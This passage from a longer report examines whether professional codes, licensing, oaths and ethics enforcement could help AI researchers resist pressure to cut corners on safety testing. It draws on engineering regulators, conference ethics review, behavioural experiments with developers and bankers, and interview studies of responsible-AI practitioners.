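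IEEE has sometimes done more. Its board once voted to support Salvador Castro, an engineer who had asked for its help and was involved in a court case. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, volunteers examined Castro's request and the member conduct committee persuaded the board. A proposed fund for members in conflict with employers or clients never started. IEEE later barred its ethics committee from advising or supporting members. In November 2017, the board voted to restore both advice and support, after a campaign described in ETHW's *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers*. The 2022 bylaws still allow, but do not require, IEEE to support engineers whose livelihood is at risk because they followed the code.

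### Losing a licence

A licensing body may also punish few people. APEGA, which regulates engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, Canada, recorded more than a hundred complaints in 2025 but completed only four disciplinary hearings. All four ended in findings of unprofessional conduct, unskilled practice or both. APEGA publishes such decisions on its website.

The main difference is that the regulator can take away a licence, and an engineer or doctor who loses one cannot get around this by moving to a less demanding employer in the same jurisdiction. APEGA can also discipline companies, which need its permit to practise engineering. An equivalent body for AI could investigate both Hanna's manager and the company that set the launch date, without having to leave the matter to the organisation with the "more substantial interest".

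Licensing bodies can therefore influence people they never investigate. An engineer whose manager asks them to sign an unsafe design can point to a penalty that the manager cannot waive. The strength of this influence depends on the chance of getting caught, and the small number of hearings could mean either that engineers behave well or that most misconduct goes undetected.

### Ethics review at conferences

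AI conferences cannot take away a researcher's membership or licence, but they can refuse a paper. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a broader impact statement covering the good and bad consequences of their work for society. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and a second group with expertise in ethics would then assess it. A flagged paper could be accepted only if that group approved it, as the conference's communications chair explained in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts*.

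The NeurIPS organisers did not reject papers solely because of a poor impact statement. They sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews to the ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year, so the ethics review directly affected very few of them. It may have influenced more authors before they submitted, an effect that the number of rejections doesn't measure.

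The separate statement is no longer compulsory. In its 2021 guidelines, NeurIPS asked authors to discuss the potential risks of their work and consider ways to reduce them. It later adopted a full code of ethics, which took several years to produce, according to *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* by Bengio, Luccioni and Raji. Authors can now describe the consequences of their research in a separate section or in the checklist that accompanies a paper. Checklists are easier to compare across thousands of papers, but also easier to fill in without much thought. Other conferences have similar arrangements. The ethics committee of the ACL, an association for research on language and computing, coordinates ethical reviewing with the organisers of the association's events, according to ACL's *2026Q1 Reports* (2026).

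The only penalty in the NeurIPS code is barring authors from presenting their work. That can matter to a doctoral student who needs publications to get a job, but an AI company can train and release a model without submitting a paper. Reviewers also usually see research after it is finished, which is too late to affect most of the decisions a safety policy covers.

### Davis's argument for codes

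The philosopher Michael Davis, who later served on the task force for ACM's 2018 code, argued that a code can bind people even if its official penalties are weak. In *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), he described a professional code as a convention among the members of a profession. An engineer who refuses to cut corners when others are willing loses the job, and the employer gets the unsafe design anyway. If all engineers follow the same code, each can refuse knowing that the employer will have trouble finding a replacement.

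Davis's example was the Challenger launch. Robert Lund, Morton Thiokol's vice president for engineering, opposed the launch until a senior manager told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Davis argued that Lund should have kept thinking as an engineer, because the code gave him a reason to refuse beyond his private conscience. On this view, members have a duty to follow the code because they benefit when others do, and an engineer who gives in while relying on colleagues to follow it is a free rider.

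ACM's leaders describe their code in similar terms. Its president called the 2018 version "a contract among ourselves as professionals", and Communications of the ACM describes a social contract about what members "expect of each other". But such a contract protects Hanna only if she believes the other testers will keep to it. They may not be ACM members, and even members may never have discussed what the code requires when a manager shortens a test. Lund gave way even though his occupation had well-established codes.

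### The social dilemma and the case for a licence

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in AI development and why we have to solve it*, started from the same problem but wanted the state to help solve it. They defined a social dilemma as a situation where society would be best off if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals don't because the personal disadvantages are too great. A company wants to make a profit and survive in its market. A developer, as a member of society, wants ethical AI but wants even more to keep their job, and the company can replace developers who object.

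Companies face a similar dilemma, since a firm that slows down on its own may lose to competitors. Strümke and colleagues argued that solving the developers' problem would solve this one too, because no company could build unethical systems if no one would do the work. They doubted that regulating companies would be enough, because laws tend to arrive after the harm or after bad habits have formed, and companies look for loopholes. Placing ethicists in development teams would not help much either, because they would have the same employer as the developers.

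They therefore proposed a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI systems, modelled on medicine. The law would require the licence, but national professional organisations would keep the registers of developers and write the code. A developer who behaved unethically could lose the licence, even if their employer had demanded it. Employers would have less to gain from firing someone who refused, because any replacement would have the same obligations.

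The paper is an argument and gives little evidence on how licensing would work in practice. Its account of the dilemma draws partly on conversations with developers who approached the authors at conferences to ask whether they should risk their jobs. It is also optimistic about medicine, describing doctors as able to refuse unethical behaviour "without the fear of repercussions", although a footnote adds that the system is not foolproof. The doctors Freidson studied often avoided a bad colleague without taking formal action. If developers did the same, one who refused unethical work would have less protection than the argument assumes.

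The effect of a licence would depend on how likely violations were to be detected, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that refusing an unsafe task gives a developer a 30 percent chance of losing the job, and that losing it would cost a year's pay. The expected cost of refusing is 0.3 years' pay. If losing a licence would cost ten years' pay, a purely self-interested developer would refuse only if doing the task carried more than a 3 percent chance of losing the licence. Many developers would also care about the harm itself, so a lower risk might be enough for them. But if nobody ever reported violations, the licence would give developers no reason to refuse beyond their own conscience.

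### How many people have to refuse

The arguments of Davis and of Strümke and colleagues both rely on the employer running out of willing people. How likely that is depends heavily on how many people the employer needs. The table gives the chance that a company can go ahead if it has ten qualified researchers and each decides independently whether to refuse.

| Chance that each researcher refuses | Company needs one willing researcher | Company needs eight |
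|---|---|---|
| 20% | almost 100% | 68% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5% |
| 90% | 65% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 10% | almost 0% |

If a company needs only one willing researcher out of ten, a code can stop it only if all ten refuse. If each refuses independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Persuading nine researchers out of ten would be a remarkable success for a code, yet the company would still find someone willing almost two times in three. If each refuses with probability 0.99, the chance that all ten do rises to about 90 percent. But if the company also looks outside and has a hundred such candidates, the chance that all refuse falls to 37 percent.

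When the company needs eight of the ten researchers, three refusals stop it. If each researcher refuses with probability 0.5, the company finds eight willing people about 5 percent of the time. If that probability is 0.3, it finds them 38 percent of the time.

One person can sign a test report, but building and training a frontier model takes many. Ordinary professional solidarity could therefore be effective against a project that most of the staff considered dangerous and still fail to stop one misleading signature. A licence that allowed only a small group to sign would help prevent such a signature, because each person would be more likely to refuse and the company could not turn to outsiders. If software took over more of the work, a company would also need fewer willing people for the larger projects.

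Real researchers do not decide independently, because they talk to one another, have the same managers and may own shares in the same company. Suppose half the time a respected colleague objects first, and each of the ten then refuses with probability 0.9. The rest of the time nobody speaks up, and each refuses with probability 0.1. Each researcher's overall probability of refusing is still 0.5, but now they tend to refuse together or go along together.

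If the company needs eight people, its chance of finding them rises from 5 to 46 percent, because nearly everyone cooperates on the quiet days. If it needs only one, the chance that all ten refuse rises from 0.1 to 17 percent. Close ties among colleagues therefore make it easier to block a task that one person could do but, in this example, harder to block one that needs most of the team. They also make the person who speaks first much more important.

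A code could influence that person as well as the rest. Ten people who each object privately may all sign if each assumes that the others do not object. If they all know that the others have read the same clause and take it seriously, one person's objection can lead the other nine to object too. Davis's convention therefore depends on common knowledge as much as on good rules, and a code that members accept when they join and then forget is unlikely to create that knowledge.

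### Objections to licensing

The most immediate difficulty is deciding who would need a licence. A frontier model depends on people who collect data, write software, run computing clusters, design tests and assess biological risks. Strümke and colleagues acknowledged that nobody has settled who counts as an AI developer, and that companies might claim their employees are not AI developers. They answered that such conditions can change and that a mandatory licence would force somebody to define the term. That is a fair reply to the claim that licensing is impossible, but it does not settle who would need a licence.

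Standards might also become outdated before an examiner could test anyone on them. Strümke and colleagues made this objection to legislation, and it applies to a licensing exam too. Anthropic alone issued nine versions of its safety policy in less than three years. In 1999, ACM opposed licensing software engineers because it considered this premature. NCEES, which sets American engineering licence exams, introduced one for software engineering in 2013 and withdrew it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. That exam failed partly because most software jobs did not require a licence, so it is weaker evidence against a mandatory scheme. A licensing exam could also test skills that change more slowly, such as reporting uncertainty or responding to a manager who asks for a misleading result.

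Licensing would keep out some capable people along with the careless, because many AI researchers trained in other fields and might lack a required degree or supervised post. Larson's history of the professions suggests that members might come to value this restriction because it protected their pay. Large companies could afford the fees and training more easily than small ones. Strümke and colleagues worried that large technology companies might "support" organisations that write codes and so influence the content. Any joint standard that slowed competitors could also raise antitrust questions.

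A company could also avoid a national licensing requirement by moving a test to an office in a country without one, unless the rule applied to every model sold in the licensing country. In the United States, recent state laws on frontier AI regulate companies and do not require their researchers to hold a licence.

A narrower scheme could avoid some of these problems by licensing only the people who sign a company's risk assessments, as already happens with some engineering work. It would be clearer who must be licensed, and most researchers could enter the field as they do now. The scheme would also target a task that a company needs only one willing person to complete. But the signatory would still depend on other people's tests, and could refuse to sign over Hanna's missing eleven days only if the report disclosed them.

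## Experiments on codes, oaths and professional identity

Nobody can yet measure how licensing would change AI researchers' behaviour. But economists, psychologists and software engineers have run experiments on milder measures, such as showing people a code of ethics, reminding them of an oath, or asking about their profession just before they have a chance to cheat. The most encouraging result is that Dutch bank advisers gave less self-serving advice after a customer asked about the oath they had sworn.

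### Showing developers the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The students were taking a third-year software engineering course and received extra credit. The professionals worked in the United States and had at least five years' experience. About half of each group, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture. They saw a short version and could open the full text. The others read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone.

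Everyone then read 11 vignettes (short descriptions of dilemmas at work) and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Six vignettes came from questions that developers had posted online, and three from an earlier study of business students. The other two resembled recent scandals, one of which was Volkswagen's sale of diesel cars whose software cut emissions only when it detected an inspection.

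The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any vignette, among students or professionals. The researchers tracked whether the students looked at the page with the code, and excluding the two who barely did so did not change the result. In the Volkswagen vignette, the response counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals would have written the test-evading software: 21 of the 49 who had seen the code and 21 of the 56 who had not.

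Knowing about the scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case after the questionnaire had been willing to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggested that well-known cases might influence developers where a code does not. But the researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of the case. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, and anyone who recognised the story also knew how badly it had ended for the company. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the researchers could not check the pattern among experienced developers.

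### How much the null result shows

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of AI ethics guidelines, called the findings "disillusioning". The headline of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), overstates the evidence. In the release, Murphy-Hill said that the team had been "unable to find any effect", which does not rule one out.

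The control group had also read that their new employer cared about ethics. If that sentence made people more careful, the experiment could detect only the code's additional effect. A company that already tells its staff to behave responsibly may gain little by also giving them the ACM code, but the experiment had no group that received neither message, so the effect of each compared with saying nothing is unknown.

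In the Volkswagen vignette, 43 percent of the professionals who saw the code would have written the software, compared with 38 percent of those who did not see it. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the code's effect runs from a decrease of 13 percentage points to an increase of 24. The code is therefore unlikely to have halved willingness to write the software, but with so small a sample, the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of 10 points, which would be well worthwhile.

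The participants' choices were also hypothetical, so nobody who refused to write the software annoyed a manager or lost a bonus. Two in five professionals admitted that they would build a device to deceive regulators, which suggests that they were not simply giving the most respectable answers. But the experiment does not show whether a code would be more useful in a real dispute, because an employee can cite it to a manager, or less useful, because refusing has consequences.

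The experiment also did not test Davis's idea of a code as a convention among colleagues. It tested whether reading an unfamiliar document changes a private decision, which is a much weaker mechanism. Only 39 of the 105 professionals had known that ACM had a code, and all 105 answered alone, with no colleagues who might back them up or take their place.

McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices in simulated decisions when there was a code, and others that found no effect. For their own study, they closely followed the design of one that found no effect, whose participants were business students.

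### Experiments with people who build AI

The closest later experiment with AI developers tested reminders and advice instead of a professional code. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of information found in a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university bootcamp, where the task counted towards their grade, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers then ran the algorithms on 20,000 people whose real test scores they knew.

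One group received representative training data. The other three received data with realistic gaps, which tend to produce biased predictions. Of these three, one got no help, one got a short non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for the gaps.

The reminder about bias made the predictions more accurate, but mostly by making the errors less erratic rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias. But most engineers who received the paper did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. Better data helped more than either. About a third of that benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to financial incentives when they had good data.

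This suggests that reminding safety testers of a problem can make them more careful in general without fixing that specific problem. It also suggests that people may put in more effort when they have the means to do the job well, so a company that cuts the time and tools for a test could make its testers less careful too. But Cowgill and colleagues warned that their results might not apply in other settings. No manager was asking the engineers for a biased algorithm, whereas someone running a test before a launch may know which answer the company would prefer.

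Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, studied a more demanding measure, in which developers worked through RESOLVEDD, a step-by-step decision method from business ethics. The developers showed more responsibility, even though they had no motivation of their own to use the method. So a required procedure may influence people who would not have chosen it. This is encouraging for safety policies, which also rely on required steps, but developers who take more responsibility do not necessarily build safer systems.

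### Bankers reminded of their profession

*Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) reports a case where people seemed to behave worse when they thought of themselves as professionals, the opposite of what codes assume. The researchers recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in the industry for an average of 11.5 years. Some answered seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them, and others answered seven unrelated questions, such as how much television they watched.

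Each employee then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew in advance whether heads or tails would win about $20 on each toss, so they could earn up to about $200 by lying. To imitate competition in banking, the researchers paid only those whose reported winnings at least matched those of a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. Nobody could tell whether a particular banker had lied, but if a large group reported honestly, about half of their tosses should be winners.

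The bankers who had answered questions about topics such as television reported 51.6 percent winning tosses, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had answered questions about their work reported 58.2 percent. If they lied only about losing tosses, they reported about 16 percent of their losses as wins (50 + 0.16 × 50 = 58). A difference this large between the groups would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time.

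The researchers repeated the experiment with 133 people from other industries, and thinking about their work did not make them significantly less honest. Questions about banking had no significant effect on 222 students either, so the thought of money probably did not explain the result. The bankers who had thought about their work agreed more strongly that social status depends mainly on financial success. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the business culture of banking favoured dishonesty, and that reminding bankers of their profession brought its norms to mind.

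A more cautious summary by the researchers' own university, the University of Zurich (2014), warned against concluding that bankers are dishonest in general, or that the whole industry has a bad culture, because the participants were not a random sample of it. The economist Thomas Stöckl also questioned the interpretation, arguing in *Dishonest or professional behavior?* (2015) that the bankers might have been doing what their profession requires, and that the experiment could not clearly distinguish this from a problematic culture.

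### The replication and the banks that refused

In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with 1,282 people in the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East and Europe, including 768 bankers. This time, bankers who thought about their work were not significantly more dishonest than those who thought about their leisure. It also made no difference whether they were winning money for themselves or for charity.

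The new sample was much larger, but it may have left out the banks where the effect was most likely. Rahwan and Fasolo (2019), in *After 2008 the reputation of bankers took a nosedive*, explained that the team had approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks. Only two took part, both commercial banks. In the original bank, about half the participants had been private bankers, asset managers, traders or investment managers. After the publicity around the first experiment, perhaps only banks confident of their culture wanted to let researchers in.

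The original effect may therefore have been a fluke, or specific to one kind of bank. Either way, the two experiments give no reason to assume that a professional identity makes people more honest, since neither the bankers nor the employees of other industries became significantly more honest when they thought about their work. If the effect was real, it depends on what people in the profession admire. Thinking about the job may lead AI researchers who see themselves as scientists to report an awkward result more fully, but it may make researchers less careful if their colleagues admire people for shipping models quickly.

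The selection problem would also affect research inside AI companies. A company that suspected its staff of cutting corners would have good reason to refuse an experiment on their honesty, so the companies that agreed would probably look more honest than the field as a whole.

### Reminders of honesty

Cohn and colleagues recommended that banks use professional oaths and ethics reminders. Research on reminders looked promising at the time, largely because of a 2008 paper by the behavioural scientists Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely. In their experiment, students were paid for each number puzzle they solved, and some reported their own scores, which let them cheat. Before the puzzles, some students wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others listed ten books they had read at school. Among the students who could cheat, those who had recalled the commandments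 claimed an average of 1.45 fewer solved puzzles than those who had listed books. Mazar and colleagues argued that people cheat only as far as they can still think of themselves as honest, and that a moral reminder lowers that limit.

In 2018, a group of 25 laboratories published a joint attempt to repeat the experiment, following a plan fixed in advance. The main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people. Those who had recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more solved puzzles than those who had recalled books, a difference that could be due to chance. With so many participants, the laboratories could rule out an effect close to the original size.

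The original paper also described an experiment closer to a professional code, in which students signed a statement that the task fell under their university's honour system. They then cheated little, if at all. The 25 laboratories did not repeat this experiment, so their result does not refute it. But their failure to replicate the commandments result is a good reason not to rely on a single small experiment, and to doubt that merely thinking about morality makes people honest. Signing a statement about the task could still work differently, because the signer makes a specific commitment that somebody may later hold against them.

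### The Dutch banker's oath

Since January 2015, Dutch law has required everyone who works in the financial sector to take an oath modelled on the Hippocratic oath. Loonen and Rutgers put the number of people covered at about 250,000. Among other things, these workers promise to weigh the interests of everyone involved and to "make the customer's interests central". They swear and sign the oath at a ceremony organised by their employer, and can be held personally accountable for breaking it.

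*The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2022) tested whether reminding bank advisers of the oath changed the advice they gave. The researchers sent 51 trained people to pose as customers at 201 branches of two large banks. Each "customer" had €12,000 in savings but was considering a loan to buy a car for €8,000. An independent Dutch budgeting institute recommended keeping about €3,800 in reserve, which left enough to buy the car without paying interest and fees on a loan. The advisers earned no commission on loans, but selling one could help them meet performance targets and advance their careers.

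In a third of the visits, the customer mentioned having heard about the banker's oath and asked what it was for. In another third, the customer complained that their own bank seemed to care more about profit than clients and asked how this bank protected clients' interests. The remaining customers asked neither question. After each visit, the customer recorded how strongly the adviser had recommended the loan and how strongly the savings. The percentages that Weitzel and Kirchler report correspond to these numbers of advisers:

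| What the customer asked about first | Favoured the loan | Neutral | Favoured savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 3 | 33 |
| Clients' interests | 24 | 8 | 35 |
| The oath | 20 | 12 | 35 |

The question about the oath reduced the share of advisers who favoured the loan from 46 to 30 percent, a statistically significant fall. The question about clients' interests reduced it to 36 percent, which was not significant. Weitzel and Kirchler concluded that mentioning the oath does more than draw attention to the customer, but the results for the two questions differ by only four advisers, which could easily be chance. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that asking about the oath helps, but hardly any that it helps more than another pointed question would.

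The reminder mainly reduced the number of advisers who pushed the product. The number who favoured using savings, which was the best advice for the customer, barely rose, from 33 to 35, while the number who were neutral rose from 3 to 12. A similar change would still be useful in safety testing. If a reminder led a tester to report that a rushed test was inconclusive instead of declaring the model safe, reviewers would have a reason to ask for more work.

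All the advisers had already sworn the oath, so the experiment tested a reminder and not the oath itself. Nearly half of those who received no reminder favoured the loan, five years after the oath became compulsory. Perhaps even more would have done so without the oath, but there was no comparison group of unsworn advisers. Before they knew the results, 122 Dutch experts in financial regulation and policy predicted that the two questions would shift the overall strength of the advice away from loans much more than they did. People who design such measures may therefore be too optimistic about them.

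It is unclear why the question worked. In *Why do oaths work?* (2023), Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval distinguish three non-monetary deterrents to breaking an oath: looking bad to the person deceived, to an audience, and to oneself. The Dutch advisers were sitting opposite a customer who had just shown knowledge of the oath, so the first deterrent was unusually strong. The advisers may also have thought that this customer was more likely to complain. An AI tester never meets the people whom a dangerous model might harm. If the oath works mainly because the customer is present, it would influence a tester less, unless colleagues or reviewers asked about it when the tester signed a report.

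Timing probably mattered as well, since the customer raised the oath minutes before the adviser made a recommendation. Cohn and colleagues had advised companies to find the moments in their work routines when employees make critical decisions, and to put reminders there. General instruction may be less effective. Weitzel and Kirchler describe an earlier experiment in which Harms (2018) used similar undercover customers to test an ethics training programme at a Dutch bank and found no effect on the advice. At an AI company, the equivalent of the customer's question might be a line on the report where the tester states how the test differed from the plan.

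### Having a code and enforcing it

An experiment usually tests one measure at one moment, but a company's code is supposed to guide its staff for years. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño looked for longer-term patterns by combining results from more than 30 years of research into unethical decisions at work. The title of their meta-analysis, *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), refers to three possible sources of such decisions: the person, the issue and the organisation.

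They examined the existence of a code separately from its enforcement. After controlling for other features of the workplace, they found that having a code had no detectable effect on unethical choices, while enforcing one was associated with fewer. This fits the null result among software developers, who read a code that nobody was going to enforce. It also fits the Dutch result, since bankers can face penalties for breaking their oath.

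By contrast, another meta-analysis, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009), found that codes had a significant positive effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top management. The two findings can be reconciled because companies that have a code are also more likely to enforce it and to have managers who take it seriously. A code can therefore appear to work until researchers separate its effect from those of enforcement and management support.

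The evidence on enforcement is not very strong either. According to the abstract of *Good apples in good barrels*, it comes from a limited number of studies. Where researchers asked employees whether their company enforced its code, they could not be sure that enforcement caused the better behaviour, because decent managers might both enforce a code and give their staff fewer reasons to break it. The paper also found that conscientious people respond more to enforcement. If this is right, careful hiring and enforcement reinforce each other, and enforcement has less effect on the people a company most needs to restrain.

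Kish-Gephart and colleagues also found that several factors were better predictors of what people did than of what they said they would do. They suggested that some unethical behaviour is impulsive, whereas most theories had assumed that people weigh up their options. Questionnaire studies like the one on the ACM code give people time to think and nothing to gain, so they may miss influences that matter on the evening before a launch.

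### A manager's order and shares at stake

None of these experiments put an employee in Hanna's position. The bankers could gain about $200 by lying, while an AI researcher may own shares whose value depends on the next release. The Dutch advisers had an indirect interest in selling the loan, but no superior was in the room telling them to recommend it. The software developers read about dilemmas at an imaginary company. None of the researchers tested whether a code helps an employee refuse a direct order, or whether it still helps when a colleague is willing to obey.

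The coin-tossing and puzzle experiments also measured deliberate lies, such as reporting heads after tossing tails. A tester who decides that a worrying result was probably a software bug may sincerely believe it, and a reminder to be honest would not necessarily change that belief. A more useful experiment would give testers ambiguous results, pay some of them more if the model passes, and check whether a professional code, a signature or a second reader made their judgments more accurate.

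An AI company could try part of this in its normal work by randomly choosing half of its test reports and requiring their authors to sign a statement listing any departures from the test plan. Outside testers who did not know which reports included the statement could then repeat a sample of the tests. If the signed reports had missed fewer dangerous abilities, the company would have better evidence for requiring the statement than any of the experiments on codes can provide.

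## Interviews and surveys of people who build AI

Many researchers have instead asked developers about real disputes at work. Most of this research concerns "responsible AI", the industry's usual name for work to make AI systems fair, explainable, private and safe. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 of these studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They found that companies had introduced specialist jobs, clearer rules and better tools since 2019, but that employees still met resistance when responsible AI work threatened to delay a product.

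The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants, while 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two ran controlled experiments, so nearly all the evidence is what people told researchers about their own companies. The review gives the share of studies that included Americans as about 80 percent in one passage and 38 percent in another, but Americans are the largest group by either figure. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed.

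### What improved after 2019

In the earliest studies, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. If anyone tested a model for bias, it was usually because of a public scandal or one employee's interest in the subject. Studies from 2023 onwards describe companies with regular testing procedures, compulsory checklists and internal audits. Staff used to write documentation on their own initiative and rarely got credit for it, but some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

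Most of these comparisons are between different people at different companies. Vaast provides stronger evidence, having interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and gone back to the same people in 2023. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Such interviews can show that attitudes have changed, but not that products have become safer.

The law seems to have influenced what practitioners care about. Four studies compared how practitioners ranked different concerns, and privacy came first in each. Deng and colleagues link this to existing privacy regulation. Practitioners in Europe were more consistently aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere and often traced this to EU rules. In the United States and Britain, practitioners more often learned about it through company policies and public debate.

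### What did not improve

More than 120 of the 161 studies found that even people assigned to responsible AI often lacked the knowledge to do it well. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked results to argue that the model was fair. A poorly trained safety tester could similarly conclude from a low score that a model is safe when the test had given it too few attempts. Some practitioners learn on the job from mentors and colleagues, so peers can teach skills as well as exert pressure.

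More than 120 studies also mentioned that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than building products. Managers assigned engineers to the main model first, and the people checking for bias had to work to the product team's timetable. Some of these checkers said they had time only for superficial tests. Others knew colleagues who avoided responsible AI and chose projects with more resources, as Parsons's theory of professional recognition would predict. Startups had even less time and money for responsible AI than large companies.

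These counts show how often researchers came across a problem, not what share of companies have it. But the complaints have persisted. Many of the nine practitioners Malone-Gawu interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025) described limited enforcement of ethical standards and pressure to put speed before reflection.

To persuade their managers, practitioners who wanted more support offered tools that took less effort, promised long-term benefits to the company's reputation, pointed to customers who were asking for explanations of a model's decisions, or warned about legal risk. Many worried that appeals to profit led to superficial compliance. Customer demand is also likely to be a weak argument for frontier safety tests, which mostly protect people who are not customers. Legal risk is a more promising argument because it gives managers a reason to act even if they do not share the employee's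 concern.

### Responsibility without authority

Three older studies examined how companies treated the people responsible for this work. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed "ethics owners", their term for staff whom technology companies had put in charge of ethical questions. They identified three industry beliefs that undermined the role: that every problem has a technical solution, that talented engineers can be trusted to make the right decisions, and that a company can only be as ethical as the market allows. According to Deng and colleagues, companies sometimes told such staff to respond to public scandals, and ideally prevent them, instead of looking for harmful bias.

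For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, in late 2019. All did work that directly affected AI products. Eleven volunteered to work on responsible AI on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Many volunteers at one organisation had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. In several cases, the company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed. Some employees got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

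Rakova and colleagues also held a conference workshop where 13 small groups discussed how to reform an imaginary AI organisation. One recommendation was to let employees at different levels veto a project. The participants already had a strong interest in responsible AI, and nobody tested the idea. A veto would have given Hanna, the invented safety tester, the authority she lacked, but she might not have used it if her manager still controlled her promotion.

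By the time of the third study, more companies had official responsible AI teams. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Their colleagues were usually friendly and willing to help in principle, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted recommendations that would delay a launch. Product teams often asked for ethical advice only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive.

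The ethics workers usually had to rely on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This could work, but whether a problem got attention depended on who raised it and who was listening. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers had built, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Reorganisations probably weaken peer norms too, because colleagues need time to learn whose work they can trust.

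Some product teams may not have known they could ask for advice. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. A director they interviewed had never consulted the fairness team and said ethical problems rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised the director's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

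When engineers did use tools for measuring fairness, they asked what score they had to reach, and the ethics workers often had no answer. Some frontier safety policies improve on this by fixing certain test scores in advance. A few participants worked at companies with compulsory impact assessments, which sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. They mostly liked this arrangement, which did not depend on one employee being brave enough to interrupt a launch.

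Elsewhere, promotions depended on launches and business targets, so an ethics worker who delayed a product risked damaging their own career as well as annoying colleagues. One man left his company because he expected to be the one to discover a problem just before or after a launch, and he saw "no protections in place" if he had to become a whistleblower. He thought people in this position were often too junior to make such decisions. Several participants said the risk was often greater for people from marginalised groups, partly because their own experience of discrimination made them feel obliged to speak up.

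### What engineers do with a concern

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers about any ethical concern they had faced at work, whether or not it involved AI. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 respondents. The engineers had been coding for 17 years on average. Their most common concerns were military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

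The outcome of an objection depended heavily on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer reported a fault in a safety simulation for construction cranes, and the company welcomed the report, investigated and found a data entry error. The same engineer later objected to software that rounded property coordinates, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He suggested marking properties near a boundary for further checks. The client refused, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender, saw no point in objecting because only closing the business would have resolved the concern.

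Hanna's objection resembles the one about insurance more than the one about cranes. Her company wants accurate tests in general, but this one would make it miss a launch date. She would probably find it easier to get a delay if the model were making errors that customers would notice.

Some engineers resisted quietly. One deliberately built a poor version of a tool for getting past spam filters, and another only pretended to complete a task. Quiet resistance can obstruct a harmful product, but in safety testing it can make a model look safer, because a discouraged tester who puts in less effort is less likely to find a dangerous ability.

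Open refusal sometimes succeeded. An engineer working on hospital software told a manager that he would not take part in a rushed update that could endanger patients, even if he lost his job, and management reconsidered. Others resigned and saw the work continue, including one whose company hired a replacement. But another engineer, the only person on his project with serious software skills, believed it could not have gone ahead without him. These cases fit the earlier calculations about refusals.

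Engineers with savings or no dependants found it easier to object, and one could afford to leave because he had received a life insurance payment after his father's death. Immigrants on work visas had less freedom, since losing a job could mean leaving the country. AI researchers at frontier companies are often well paid, which should make resigning easier, but the prospect of future earnings can make them less independent because they may lose promised shares if they leave. In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), the founder of a tax software company said that people earning seven figures will ignore a lot.

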